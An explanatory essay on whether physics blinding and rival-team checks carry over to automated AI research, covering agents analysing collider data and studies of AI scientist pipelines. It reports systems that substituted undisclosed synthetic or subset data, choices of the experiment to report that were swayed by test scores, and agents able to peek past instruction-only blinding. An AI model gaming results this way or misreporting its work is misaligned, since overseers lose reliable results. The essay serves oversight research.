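# Where physics blinding and rival-team checks break down in automated machine learning research

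## How physicists hide results and use rival teams, and what an automated research pipeline does

In a blind analysis, experimental scientists fix every step before any of them can see the result. Physicists hide a number until then, much as medical researchers keep patients and doctors from knowing who received the real treatment. The practice has spread through nuclear and particle physics since the 1990s. Physicists often also use a rival team, which measures the same quantity separately without seeing the first team's result.

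An automated research pipeline is a system of AI agents (programs built on language models that can write and run code) that proposes ideas, runs experiments, analyses them and reports the results. It can make many of the same mistakes as a physicist, and it runs far more experiments. Whether hiding results and using rival teams would guard against its mistakes depends on why those methods work in physics.

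### Why people stop looking

Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, defines experimenter's bias as the unintended influence of earlier results or theoretical expectations on a measurement. It most often arises, without any dishonesty, when analysts check a measurement's dozens of possible sources of error only until they feel satisfied, which happens sooner if the result matches the accepted value. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (Golub, 2023) quotes Richard Feynman's account of the physicists who remeasured the charge of the electron after Robert Millikan. They looked harder for mistakes when their number came out well above Millikan's than when it came out close to his. Physicists call this a stopping bias. Even if every correction such a team makes is right, the published number still leans toward the old one, because the team stopped before finding the errors that pushed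 it that way.

Bias can also enter in a less obvious way, through the choice of "cuts", the rules about which recorded events to keep. Often a range of cuts would serve equally well, and the result varies slightly across that range. Roodman estimates that someone who watches the result while choosing a cut can shift the result by about the size of the statistical error.

How often any of this happens is hard to establish. Roodman points to a set of measurements of the ratio of B meson lifetimes (B mesons are short-lived particles containing a bottom quark) that agree more closely than their stated errors would predict. Chance would produce such close agreement only 1.5% of the time. Overestimated errors could also explain it, so the evidence is only suggestive. Lyons (2016), in *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, describes a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks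 after making several corrections to its data and deciding which runs to accept. Luis Alvarez suggested that the group repeat the work blind, and it published nothing further on free quarks.

### Three ways to hide a result

An early case is F. G. Dunnington's measurement, published in 1933, of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His answer was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector. As Roodman recounts, Dunnington asked his machinist to pick an arbitrary angle around 340 degrees, and he didn't measure it accurately until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. Until then he could check the rest of the experiment without knowing whether the answer was the one he wanted. The exact angle was the key, the information that reveals a hidden result.

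Modern experiments usually do this in software, with a hidden offset. KTeV, an experiment on particles called kaons, built the following rule into its fitting program:

hidden value = *s* × fitted value + *C*

Here *C* is a secret random constant and *s* is a secret choice of +1 or −1. The analysts see only the hidden value.

In an invented example, earlier experiments put a quantity at 20.0, and a new team's first fit gives 20.2 with an uncertainty of 0.5. An unblinded team would be pleased with the agreement and might stop there. But suppose the blinding program draws *s* = −1 and *C* = 37.4. The team then sees only −20.2 + 37.4 = 17.2 and can't tell whether its result agrees with the earlier ones, so it works through its whole list of checks and finds a miscalibrated thermometer. Correcting for it changes the displayed value from 17.2 to 16.0. The team learns that the correction shifts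 the result by 1.2 units, but not that it moves the real result up, away from the accepted value. The team can still check the data for consistency. If one half gives a displayed value of 15.7 and the other gives 16.3, the true values also differ by 0.6. When the checks are done, the key holder unblinds the result by releasing *s* and *C*. The team publishes 37.4 − 16.0 = 21.4, which is nearly three error bars from the accepted value.

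An offset suits a measurement of one number, but searches for very rare events need a different method, the hidden signal region. Roodman's example is a search for a kaon decay into a muon and an electron, which the accepted theory did not predict, in an experiment sensitive to one such decay in 10¹¹. With so few events, keeping or dropping one could change the conclusion. So the team draws a box around the region of the plot where genuine decays would fall and hides every event inside it. The team then sets its cuts and estimates the background. The box starts somewhat larger than the final region so that the team can choose the last cuts blind as well. The team then opens the box and reports whatever it finds.

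A plot can reveal a result even when the fitted value is hidden. BABAR, an experiment that compared B mesons with their antiparticles, hid its fitted result behind an offset, but a plot of decay times would still have shown the difference between the two. The collaboration therefore flipped one of the two distributions and shifted the time axis by a secret amount in the plots it displayed. It also banned drawing the fitted curve over the data points, because the curve would have revealed the result, and plotted only the differences between the curve and the data. A cruder method mixes an unknown number of simulated events into the real data and removes them at the end.

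None of these methods covers every case. When physicists search for a new particle of unknown mass, there is no single place to put the box, and Roodman thinks such searches may be the most exposed to bias.

### The Muon g-2 clock

Muon g-2, an experiment at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, used the most elaborate recent blind. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a small magnet. Its strength, written *g*, is slightly more than 2, and the excess depends on every kind of particle in nature, including any not yet discovered. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found an excess that eventually stood about 3.5 standard deviations from theory. Many people had reason to hope for a particular answer from the new experiment.

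The experiment stored muons in a magnetic ring and measured how fast their spins turned relative to their direction of travel. It recorded the particles that decaying muons threw off, and a master clock timed those recordings. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) says that the key holders moved the clock from its nominal 40 MHz to a secret value between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. An analyst who assumes 40 MHz gets the spin frequency wrong by an unknown proportion, between 25 and 75 parts per million. That range is about 400 times wider than the experiment's final uncertainty of 127 parts per billion, so nobody could guess the true frequency.

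According to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?*, two Fermilab scientists from outside the collaboration set the clock in March 2018, and only they were to know the setting while the experiment took data. In the final report, the collaboration thanks three people, Bock, Lykken and Ford, for setting the clock and watching its stability. To check that the master clock was steady without learning its rate, the collaboration compared it with a second blinded clock that ran independently.

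On top of this came a software layer. Five teams analysed the spin frequency, each behind its own secret offset, so that no team could compare its number with another's. The unblinding of the last and largest block of data, from 2020 to 2023, then went in stages:

1. Each team finished its analysis, and other members reviewed the details and the error estimates.
2. The teams moved to one common offset, still secret, and compared results for the first time. The collaboration's own account, *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025), records that the comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses that entered the average. Fixing them changed results by a few parts per billion.
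3. The collaboration froze every part of the calculation. Its rule, as *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2* states it, was that unblinding required unanimous agreement.
4. The collaboration removed the hardware blind. The true clock frequency enters the formula as a single factor, which *Run 2/3 measurement of the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2025) calls the unblinding factor, so the reveal amounted to putting in one number.

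On June 3, 2025, Fermilab presented a value of 0.001165920705 for the excess, (*g* − 2)/2, from all its data. This agrees with the Brookhaven value and with the newest theoretical prediction, which had changed in the meantime.

According to the final report, the collaboration found three faults in its earlier published results while the last data were still hidden, including a sign error. All three corrections changed the result in the same direction, and together they moved the result from the second block of data by 98 parts per billion, nearly half its stated uncertainty. The collaboration settled the corrections before the final unblinding, so nobody could know whether they would bring the old and new results closer together or move them further apart. But the sign error had gone undetected through an earlier blind analysis, which shows that blinding removes a motive for overlooking mistakes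 without exposing the mistakes themselves.

### Why cosmologists needed another method

Cosmologists adopted blinding later and could not simply borrow these techniques. Muir, Bernstein and colleagues (2020), in *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments*, explain why for the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to infer quantities such as the density of matter in the universe. The survey has no separate signal region to hide, because the same data are used for both the result and the checks. It also combines several kinds of measurement, such as how galaxies cluster and how gravity distorts their shapes. These all depend on the same underlying parameters, so shifting one measurement alone would make it visibly inconsistent with the others.

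The survey's first-year analysis had hidden only the final parameter values. Muir and colleagues call this a thin curtain: someone forgets to run the blinding code, or plots a theoretical curve over the measurements, and the secret is out. Altering the original images is probably impossible short of replacing them with simulated ones. They chose a point in between, the summary statistics (curves that describe, for instance, how strongly galaxies cluster at each separation on the sky). Their rule for each point on each curve is:

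blinded value = measured value + (prediction for shifted parameters − prediction for reference parameters)

The shift in the parameters is secret. Because all the predictions use the same shift, every curve moves together, as if the data had come from a slightly different universe. A real fault in the data, such as a disagreement between two halves of the survey, should remain visible after the change. The method is approximate and works best when the true universe is close to the reference one. In the team's tests on simulated third-year data, it hid the parameters without much harm to the consistency checks.

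Their paper also shows that most checks assume a model. If near and distant supernovae imply different parameters, the difference may be a processing error or a discovery. The original evidence for dark energy was in effect a mismatch of this sort. Researchers therefore have to decide which comparisons are checks and which are results before they can hide the results and leave the checks open.

### The case against blinding

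Golub, a physicist at North Carolina State University, thinks blinding is overkill, mainly because it makes systematic errors harder to notice. These errors, which push every reading the same way, often come to light only during the measurement, and seeing the result is one way to catch them. KTeV had to drop the secret sign from its offset early because it interfered with evaluating these errors. Unexpected events inside a covered region also go unexamined. Golub cites Burton Richter's recollection of a search for a rare pion decay, in which Richter's group concentrated on suppressing background because an earlier experiment had set a very low limit on the signal. CERN, the European laboratory, then saw a signal about a hundred times larger than that limit, and Richter found it in his own data, where it had been visible from the first day.

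Golub also doubts that the bias blinding is meant to prevent is real. A 2005 review by Klein and Roodman had shown that past measurements of four quantities were closer to the averages at the time than to the values physicists accept now. Golub answers that the big jumps in measured values coincide with big gains in accuracy, and therefore probably with new techniques. His argument is reasonable, because a flaw common to everyone using an old technique would leave the same pattern as bias. Klein and Roodman conceded that the record is inconclusive.

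One reply to Golub is that a good blind hides very little. Lyons says analysts should keep most of the real data in view and hide only what would tell them how it affects the answer, though he grants that blind analyses usually take longer. Physicists can still make changes after unblinding, but Lyons describes an unwritten rule that they change nothing "unless people would regard you as stupid not to do so". Muon g-2 also counts against Golub's objection, because its teams worked behind two layers of blinding and still tracked down a drift in detector response that biased their results by only 21 to 46 parts per billion. Richter's story can support either side, since an expectation inherited from an earlier experiment kept him from looking. Golub's objection is strongest against covered signal regions, where the surprise may be in the part nobody is allowed to see, and much weaker against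 a simple offset.

### What a rival team adds

Blinding reduces bias toward a desired result, but it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes such as sign errors. A second team writing its own code is unlikely to make the same mistake, so a disagreement between the teams can expose it. This works only if the teams differ. The five Muon g-2 teams used four methods of reconstructing particles from detector signals, and two further teams with separate code calculated the magnetic field and agreed to about 4 parts per billion. But they all relied on one ring and one set of detectors, so a fault in the apparatus could have passed every comparison, and catching it would take a separate experiment. Even separate experiments can miss an error: *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2021) describes a particle physics result that other groups replicated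 but that turned out to be false. Having several teams also lets a collaboration pick the answer it likes. Lyons recommends deciding beforehand how to report the results, as experiments at CERN's LEP collider did by naming one analysis in advance as the official one and using the rest for confirmation.

### The research loop

Barlow's *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a typical experiment in which physicists arrange for the phenomenon to occur, record events, reconstruct the particles, select events with cuts, and then compare the distributions with theory. Analysts revisit the later steps, but the recorded events do not change.

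A research pipeline repeats the entire sequence, perhaps hundreds of times. Suppose its task is to find a training method that makes a small language model better at arithmetic. An agent proposes a change, writes the code, and trains the model on the training data, the examples the model learns from. It then scores the trained model on a validation set, a separate collection of problems used to choose between candidate methods. The agent uses the score to decide what to try next, then starts again. Only the chosen method should be scored on the held-out set, a collection of problems kept out of the research altogether, and that score is the one to report. A benchmark, which is a fixed public set of tasks with a scoring rule, often serves as one of these sets.

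Researchers keep a held-out set because validation scores become less reliable as they are reused to choose between methods. A training run depends on its seed, the number that fixes its random choices, so the same method scores slightly differently with different seeds, and the best of a hundred scores is partly luck. Statisticians call the resulting upward error selection bias. Adaptive reuse, which means choosing each experiment based on earlier scores on the same data, makes the bias worse because the methods are gradually fitted to the quirks of those particular problems. The closest equivalent to a held-out set in Roodman's review is a method for measurements that physicists cannot otherwise blind, in which they fix the analysis using part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the whole dataset.

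A hidden offset would do little in this loop. Adding the same secret constant to every validation score would leave the order of the candidates unchanged, and the agent needs only the order. Flipping the sign, as KTeV did, would lead the agent to pursue the worst method. Physicists can work with an offset in place because their analysis doesn't require the result, whereas the pipeline uses the result to choose its next step. In that respect the loop is closer to the search for a particle of unknown mass, which physicists also find hard to blind.

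### What the physics methods rely on

Five conditions lie behind the cases above. Physicists seldom spell them out, since a large experiment meets most of them without trying.

1. The analyst cannot remake the data. Muon g-2 took six years to record its muons, and nobody could order a fresh batch because the first looked wrong. An agent produces new data with every training run and can quietly drop the runs it does not report.
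2. The key is out of reach. The people who knew the clock frequency did not belong to the collaboration, and the shift was in the recorded data, so there was no line of code to delete. An agent may be working on the same computer that stores the test answers, which makes the choice of key holder a harder one in AI research.
3. The result comes out once. After the unblinding a physicist knows the answer, and the same data can never be blind for that person again. A benchmark gives out a score every time someone asks.
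4. The teams make separate errors. Different methods and separate code gave the Muon g-2 comparisons their value, and several agents running on one language model may all make the same mistake.
5. There is one quantity to measure. The muon's magnetism is the same at Brookhaven as at Fermilab, so a disagreement between the two would have meant that at least one was wrong. The benefit of a training method can depend on the size of the model, the data and the tuning, and two careful teams may get different answers that are both correct.

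## AI agents that analyse particle physics data under a staged unblinding rule

The simplest way to test blinding on AI agents is to keep the physics and replace only the human analyst. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, March 2026, updated June 2026) does this with a system called Just Furnish Context (JFC). JFC takes a short written request, such as measuring the mass of the Z boson (a heavy particle that carries the weak force), and produces a full analysis and written report. It works on archived collisions, so its agents can't collect new data, and most of the quantities it measures already have published values.

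### The agents and their results

JFC runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An orchestrator agent assigns the work, an executor agent writes and runs the analysis, and other agents fix faults and write the report. Six kinds of reviewer agent check the work at different stages. One of them sees only the original request and the finished work, so it judges the physics without relying on the system's own rulebook. An arbiter agent then passes the work, returns it for changes or refers it to a person. Every agent below the orchestrator starts with no memory and learns about earlier steps only from written files.

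The collision data come from ALEPH and DELPHI, two detectors at CERN's old LEP collider, and from CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. In March, the project page of Moreno and colleagues listed nine measurements and warned that none had gone through peer review or a collaboration's internal review. The June paper lists ten and presents results from six, all run with Claude Opus 4.8. It offers these results as evidence of what the system can do, rather than as measurements to rely on, and the team examined only two of them closely.

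Of the nine agent results compared with published values, eight fell within two combined error bars. The ninth, the width of the Z (a measure of how quickly it decays), was 3.4 error bars too low, which the agents attributed in their report to an imperfect correction for events lost at some collision energies. The eight agreements are weaker evidence than they look because the agents' error bars are wide. Their uncertainty on the Z mass is thirteen times ALEPH's. Their value for the strength of the strong force is almost 10% below the accepted one and counts as agreement only because its uncertainty is about 17%.

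### From simulated data to the full result

At the start of each analysis, the agents define the signal region that is to stay hidden. Until late in the process they fit only "Asimov" data, an artificial dataset in which every count equals its expected value. They also inject artificial signals to see whether the fit recovers them. The executor then runs the analysis on a random 10% of the real signal-region data, chosen with a fixed seed. If the reviewers pass this step, the pipeline stops and gives a person the 10% results, a draft report and a checklist with seven criteria:

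1. The background model passes its tests in all the regions set aside for validation.
2. The agents have evaluated the systematic uncertainties, and the fit is stable.
3. The expected results make physical sense.
4. The fit recovers injected signals.
5. The 10% sample shows no unexpected problems.
6. The agents have resolved all reviews, and the arbiter has passed the work.
7. The draft report is ready to publish apart from the full results.

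The person can approve, request changes or halt the analysis, and the executor may fit all the data only after approval. Moreno and colleagues argue that agents can take over execution and review, but that "the scientific judgment to unblind a result should not be" automated. The pause also lets a supervisor object to the method before seeing a final answer that could sway them.

The 10% sample, however, already gives a rough estimate of the final result. The result from a random tenth of the data typically differs from the full result by about three times the full sample's statistical error. For the fraction of the Z's decays into quarks that produce bottom quarks, the agents' statistical error was 0.0027 and their total uncertainty 0.0228. The 10% result would therefore usually land within about 0.008 of the final one, roughly a third of the total uncertainty. Anyone who knew the published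 value could already see whether the final result was likely to fall above or below it. If the person then requests changes, the agents revise the analysis and look at the 10% sample again. Adding a hidden offset to the 10% fit would let everyone check its quality without seeing its central value, but the paper doesn't describe one.

### Instructions and locks

A standing instruction keeps JFC's agents away from the rest of the signal region: "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved." The agents also leave the real data points out of their plots. The paper describes no encryption, file permissions or separate computer that would stop an agent from opening the data early, and the executor starts surveying the datasets in the second phase. The paper describes the halt before full unblinding as automatic, but the orchestrator responsible for it is also an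 agent.

Muon g-2's secret clock setting altered the recorded data themselves, so the blinding did not depend on analysts following a rule. JFC instead relies on instructions, which protect the result only if the agents follow them. JFC reports that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context, and gives the example of an agent that keeps using fixed font sizes after being told not to. An early look at the data would be harder to notice than a wrong font size, because it might leave no trace in the report. JFC keeps a log of decisions, failures and approvals, but the paper doesn't mention a record of which files each agent opened. The paper reports no early peeking, but it also doesn't describe any check that would have caught it.

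A lock would be fairly easy to add, because the data are fixed. The supervisor could keep the signal-region events on another machine and release them only after approval. But these datasets are public, so the supervisor would also have to restrict the agent's internet access to stop it from downloading a second copy.

Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2025), in *Agents of Discovery*, came closer to locking the agents out of the answer. They gave agents simulated collisions that included a few events from an invented particle, without the labels identifying those events. Their program used the labels for scoring only after the agents had submitted their answers. In some runs, the agents could also call a feedback tool that compared their attempts with the truth. The tool returned the performance without revealing the labels, but each call still gave the agents some information about the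 hidden answer.

### A correction after the reveal

One JFC analysis shows why early access matters. It measured how often Higgs bosons decay into pairs of tau particles (heavy relatives of the electron), on a scale where 1 is the rate the accepted theory predicts. The first fit to the full data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then noticed that it had given the top-quark background an arbitrary 35% uncertainty, although it had already measured that background in a separate region. When it added that measurement to the fit, the result moved to 1.20 ± 1.13, close to the 1.01 that CMS had published.

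The new fit is probably better because it uses a measured background instead of an arbitrary guess. Moreno and colleagues credit the agent with finding and correcting the problem on its own. But the agent made the correction after seeing the first result, which is also the pattern Feynman described in the measurements after Millikan. That result was well within one error bar of the theory, so it gave no reason for a correction, and nobody knows whether the agent would have re-examined the top quarks if the first fit had given 1.05. The first two items on the checklist were meant to settle the background model and the fit before anyone saw the result.

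### Numbers the model already knows

JFC's agents cannot be blind to the accepted answer. A language model's training data almost certainly includes the mass of the Z boson, and JFC doesn't try to hide such numbers. Its agents must survey two or three published analyses before they start, and the request for the bottom-quark measurement calls for a comparison with ALEPH's published values.

Physicists usually aren't either. Everyone on Muon g-2 could look up the Brookhaven result, and the blinding worked because they couldn't compare their own result with it. The same should hold for a language model. In the invented example from the previous section, the accepted value was 20.0 and the program displayed 37.4 minus the fitted value. An agent that remembers 20.0 still can't tell which choice of cuts would bring its result closer to that value. If it gave up on the analysis and reported 20.0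 as the displayed value, unblinding would give 17.4. Remembering the accepted value is most dangerous when the agent can also see its own unaltered result, so JFC's missing lock is a bigger problem than its model's training.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not seem to work. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) asked Claude to rank drug targets among 100 genes using only the data supplied. When Claude could see the gene names, it ranked KRAS, a famous cancer gene, first for colorectal cancer and cited existing drugs that the data didn't mention. When codes replaced the names, it ranked KRAS fifth. Across four cancers, the codes changed 16% of the top 20 choices. Some of that change may be ordinary variation between runs, but Claude can only have cited the drugs from memory.

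Codes also do a poor job of hiding what they stand for. Cuccarese notes that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS. The problem is worse in particle physics, where a large peak near 91 GeV in electron–positron collisions can only be the Z boson. Hiding a physical quantity requires changing the numbers, such as by adding an offset.

Memory also makes it harder to judge an agent by whether it reproduces a known result. In *Identity or Evidence?* (2026), a model made 286 decisions about clinical outcomes. It was 78% accurate with the real names and the evidence, 84% with the names but no evidence, and 53% with the evidence but codes in place of the names, about what it would get by always choosing the most common answer. The paper cautions that the codes also removed useful context, and that leaving out the evidence changed the task. Even so, the model could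 score well without the data it was supposed to analyse.

One check for this is to ask the model for the answer without giving it the data. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) did so for published effect sizes, flagged the studies where the model came very close, and found that its main results largely held up. The check would be little use for the Z, because any capable model would be flagged, whether or not it had used its memory in the analysis. JFC's wrong value for the Z width is more informative, since an agent copying from memory would have got it right. A single repeat of the Higgs analysis with another model, Claude Fable 5, returned a negative rate, which would not have come from memory either. These misses are evidence against outright copying, but an agent could still stop looking for errors once its result seemed right.

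JFC also measured the Lund jet plane, a map of how sprays of particles split, which had no published value from electron–positron collisions. The model therefore could not have recalled the answer, but there was also no earlier result to check it against, so the paper calls it a candidate measurement.

### A study told not to tune

In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents running on OpenAI's models repeat a simulation study whose results were already published. The study was for CEPC, a proposed electron–positron collider, and the agents had to calculate *I*₃, a number used to test whether two Z bosons show quantum correlations. The researchers told the agents not to consult or aim for the published values, but the agents' first task was to inspect the original paper and its source files, which were stored locally. They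 acknowledge that no technical barrier kept the agents from the numbers, and they decline to call the study blinded.

Gao and colleagues fixed the definitions, event selections, seeds and error calculation before evaluating the final sample of 200,000 simulated collisions, and formally compared the results with the published ones only after that. All four values agreed to within 2% (2.774 against 2.823, for example), and the researchers changed nothing afterwards. Freezing the analysis rules out tuning after the comparison, but the agent could still have steered towards the known numbers during development, and a tenth of the final sample came from the development runs. As in JFC, the agent was under an instruction, but Gao and colleagues describe more accurately what such an instruction can guarantee.

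### Sealed worlds

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later test that shares several authors with JFC, enforces blinding much more strictly. It gives an agent one simulated dataset and up to seven and a half hours to write an analysis program. It then freezes the program and runs it offline on between 10 and 40 further datasets, depending on the task. These "sealed worlds" have different secret values and different detector behaviour, so a program that always reports the known Higgs mass of 125 GeV will be wrong in a world where the mass is 115 GeV.

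The score also penalises error bars that are too wide or too narrow. For each world, the basic penalty relative to an expert's analysis is:

penalty = ln(*σ* / *σ*_ref) + ½(*z*² − 1)

Here *σ* is the agent's uncertainty, *σ*_ref is the expert's, and *z* is the agent's error divided by *σ*. An agent that matches the expert's precision loses no points if its answer is one error bar off, and 4 points if it is three error bars off. An agent that doubles accurate error bars to be safe loses about 0.3 points per world on average. JFC would therefore lose points here for the wide uncertainties that helped its results agree with published values. A further term penalises an error shared by all the worlds.

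Gemini 4 Argon did best, averaging 60% of the expert analyses' score, while GPT-6 Astra reached 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 31%. *Collider-Bench* (2026) had earlier tested six agents, and none reliably matched a physicist working with an agent. But it asked them to reproduce published analyses, where memory might help.

Sealed worlds test the method but do not protect the real data. They would fit into JFC's fourth criterion, where the agents currently choose the signals they then recover. Someone outside the analysis could choose those signals instead, keep them secret, and run the frozen program on the real data only if it passed the test.

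### When the data are fixed and the quantity is physical

Most of the physicists' routine carries over to AI agents that analyse collision data. The recorded collisions don't change, so a supervisor can freeze the program, rerun it and check that nothing changed after approval. The Z boson has a single true width, so the agents' disagreement with ALEPH's measurement pointed to a mistake they could trace. The supervisor's main addition would be a lock on the data, because an instruction not to look is much weaker protection.

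Agents have an advantage over physicists, who can't be blind to the same data twice. A new agent can start blind if nobody gives it the old logs and its model has not been trained on the result. A JFC analysis takes about ten hours, so a supervisor could order a new blind analysis after every mistake. But the supervisor would remember the earlier answers and could keep ordering analyses until one looked right. To prevent that, the supervisor would need to decide in advance which run counts, as the LEP experiments did when they named one official analysis.

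## Two AI scientist systems that choose their own benchmarks and results

An agent in particle physics analyses collisions that somebody else recorded, whereas a machine learning research pipeline often picks its own dataset, splits it into training and test sets, decides how to score the results and chooses which experiment goes into the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such pipelines for four faults: picking easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, picking flattering metrics, and reporting whichever experiment did best on the test data.

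### The two systems

Agent Laboratory, which AMD developed with Johns Hopkins University, takes a research idea from a person, then reviews the literature, makes a plan, prepares data, runs experiments and writes a report. People can step in at any stage or let it run alone.

The AI Scientist v2, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, also comes up with the research ideas. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's experiments as a tree search. The system writes and runs several experiments in parallel, a language model picks the most promising, and the system writes variations on it. The search has four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. The best experiment from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. The system also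 reruns these best experiments with new random seeds to get averages and error bars.

In 2025, Sakana's team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

### A task the models had not seen

The language models inside these systems were probably trained on questions or answers from most public benchmarks, a problem called contamination, so a high score on one of those benchmarks could come from memory. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels each row "accept" or "reject", and the research system has to develop a program that learns to predict the label from examples.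 The rule combines several conditions that must all hold, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red", "an even number of squares" or "the first triangle comes before the first diamond".

Because the researchers invented the task, they could also set its difficulty and calculate the best expected score for an honest method. In most of the tests, they supplied a "state of the art" score for the systems to beat.

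### Choosing 4 of 20 benchmarks

For the first test, Luo and colleagues built 20 benchmarks from the task, ranging from very easy to very hard. Each had 2,000 training items, 500 validation items and 1,000 test items, and a random five-letter code for a name. They listed lower state-of-the-art scores for harder benchmarks. For every run, they shuffled the list of benchmarks and asked the system to choose four. Each system did 1,000 runs with the listed scores and 1,000 without them, and the researchers stopped each run once the system had chosen.

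Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four benchmarks on the list. It did so in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it chose benchmarks, and in 79.6% of 927 runs when the researchers removed the listed scores. A random choice would produce those four about once in 4,845 runs. Because the researchers had shuffled the list, taking the first four amounted to drawing a random sample and didn't favour easy benchmarks. With a real list, whoever wrote it would in effect choose the benchmarks.

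The AI Scientist v2 often failed to name any benchmarks. When it did, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't see the listed scores. Luo and colleagues count this as a bias towards easy benchmarks. A milder explanation is that the system relied on the scores because the benchmark names were meaningless and it had almost no other information. It also had instructions to justify its choice by how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which encourages a favourable selection. Whatever the reason, the resulting papers would rely too much on easy benchmarks.

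### Noise as a trap for peeking

To catch a system using test data in training, the researchers flipped some labels at random and didn't tell the system. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a program that has learned the hidden rule perfectly will score 80%, because its answers won't match the flipped labels. Nothing in the symbols reveals which labels were flipped, so a score well above 80% means something has gone wrong. The researchers used noise levels of 20% and 30%, sometimes in all the data and sometimes only in the validation and test sets. They ran each system 20 times.

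Luo and colleagues found no case of either system peeking at the test data. Kasirzadeh said in a talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that the systems do peek, but the paper she co-wrote reports the opposite. Something other than peeking did set off the trap.

Agent Laboratory once scored 71% when the maximum should have been 70%. It had used only part of the dataset, and a smaller sample makes it easy to gain one point by chance. In another run it created a synthetic dataset, writing in its logs that this would make training or prototyping faster. Neither run's paper mentioned the change to the data.

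The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five runs, three times with a score of 100%. In all five, it either used a subset of the data or generated a new dataset, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. A generated dataset would have contained none of the planted noise, which would explain the perfect scores.

The trap can miss peeking at the test data, because it catches only peeking that lifts a score above the maximum possible without it. Nine of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 60% on a task where guessing gives 50%, and methods that weak could have gained from the test data while staying under that maximum. Even if the trap were perfect, 20 clean runs would be compatible with a system that peeks in about one run in seven.

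### Two metrics that disagree

Testing for flattering metrics required two that were equally reasonable but could give different answers. Luo and colleagues invented a pair. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to rows with more kinds of shape:

shape-weighted accuracy = (number of different shapes, summed over correctly labelled rows) / (the same sum over all rows)

Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. The researchers then flipped the labels of 30% of the test rows that contained all four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more. A simple baseline program scored 68.0% by shape and 71.5% by colour. When they flipped labels on the rows with all four colours instead, it scored 66.6% by shape and 61.6% by colour. A system picking the higher score would report colour-weighted accuracy in the first case and shape-weighted accuracy in the second.

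Neither system did this consistently over its 40 runs. Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended on the order of the instructions. When they listed the shape metric first, it used only shape in all 20 runs, including the ten in which shape was the less flattering metric. When they listed colour first, it reported both metrics in 17 runs and only shape in three. Shape was the more flattering metric in those three, but three runs are too few to show a preference for flattering results.

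The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 runs and only the shape metric in two. In the other 16 it used neither, and substituted measures such as training loss or one it invented. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. An arbitrary choice is less harmful than a biased one because it doesn't push every result upwards, but it still makes the results hard to compare with anyone else's.

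### Choosing which experiment to report

Both systems run many experiments and use a language model to choose between them. Agent Laboratory's model scores each experiment from 0 to 1, while The AI Scientist's compares all the experiments and picks one. Both models have access to each experiment's test-set results. The test set is supposed to be held out, so the choice should depend only on validation scores.

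Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 research projects, choosing them so that training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking. They then made a second version in which they reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same way in both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version, ten for each project.

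| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Changing only the worst experiment's test score made The AI Scientist v2 go from never choosing that experiment to choosing it about half the time. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but by less. This is the study's clearest finding against the systems, and it results from how people designed them. The task description said that the test labels were withheld, yet both pipelines calculated test scores and passed them to the model making the choice. A better language model might ignore those scores, but removing them would be safer.

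The experiment doesn't show how wrong the systems' published numbers are, because the researchers made the test and validation scores disagree completely, and in practice these scores mostly agree. How much a lucky choice adds to a reported score depends on how many experiments the system compares and how large the test set is.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a pipeline tries 20 methods that are all equally good, each of which would get 80% right on an unlimited supply of test items. It scores each one on 1,000 items. The standard error of a single score is

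√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

Chance will raise some methods' scores and lower others. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 2.4 points (1.87 × 1.26). The pipeline therefore reports about 82.4% for a method whose true accuracy is 80%, and appears to have found an improvement when there is none. This selection bias grows to about 3.2 points with 100 methods, and shrinks to about 0.7 with 20 methods and 10,000 test items.

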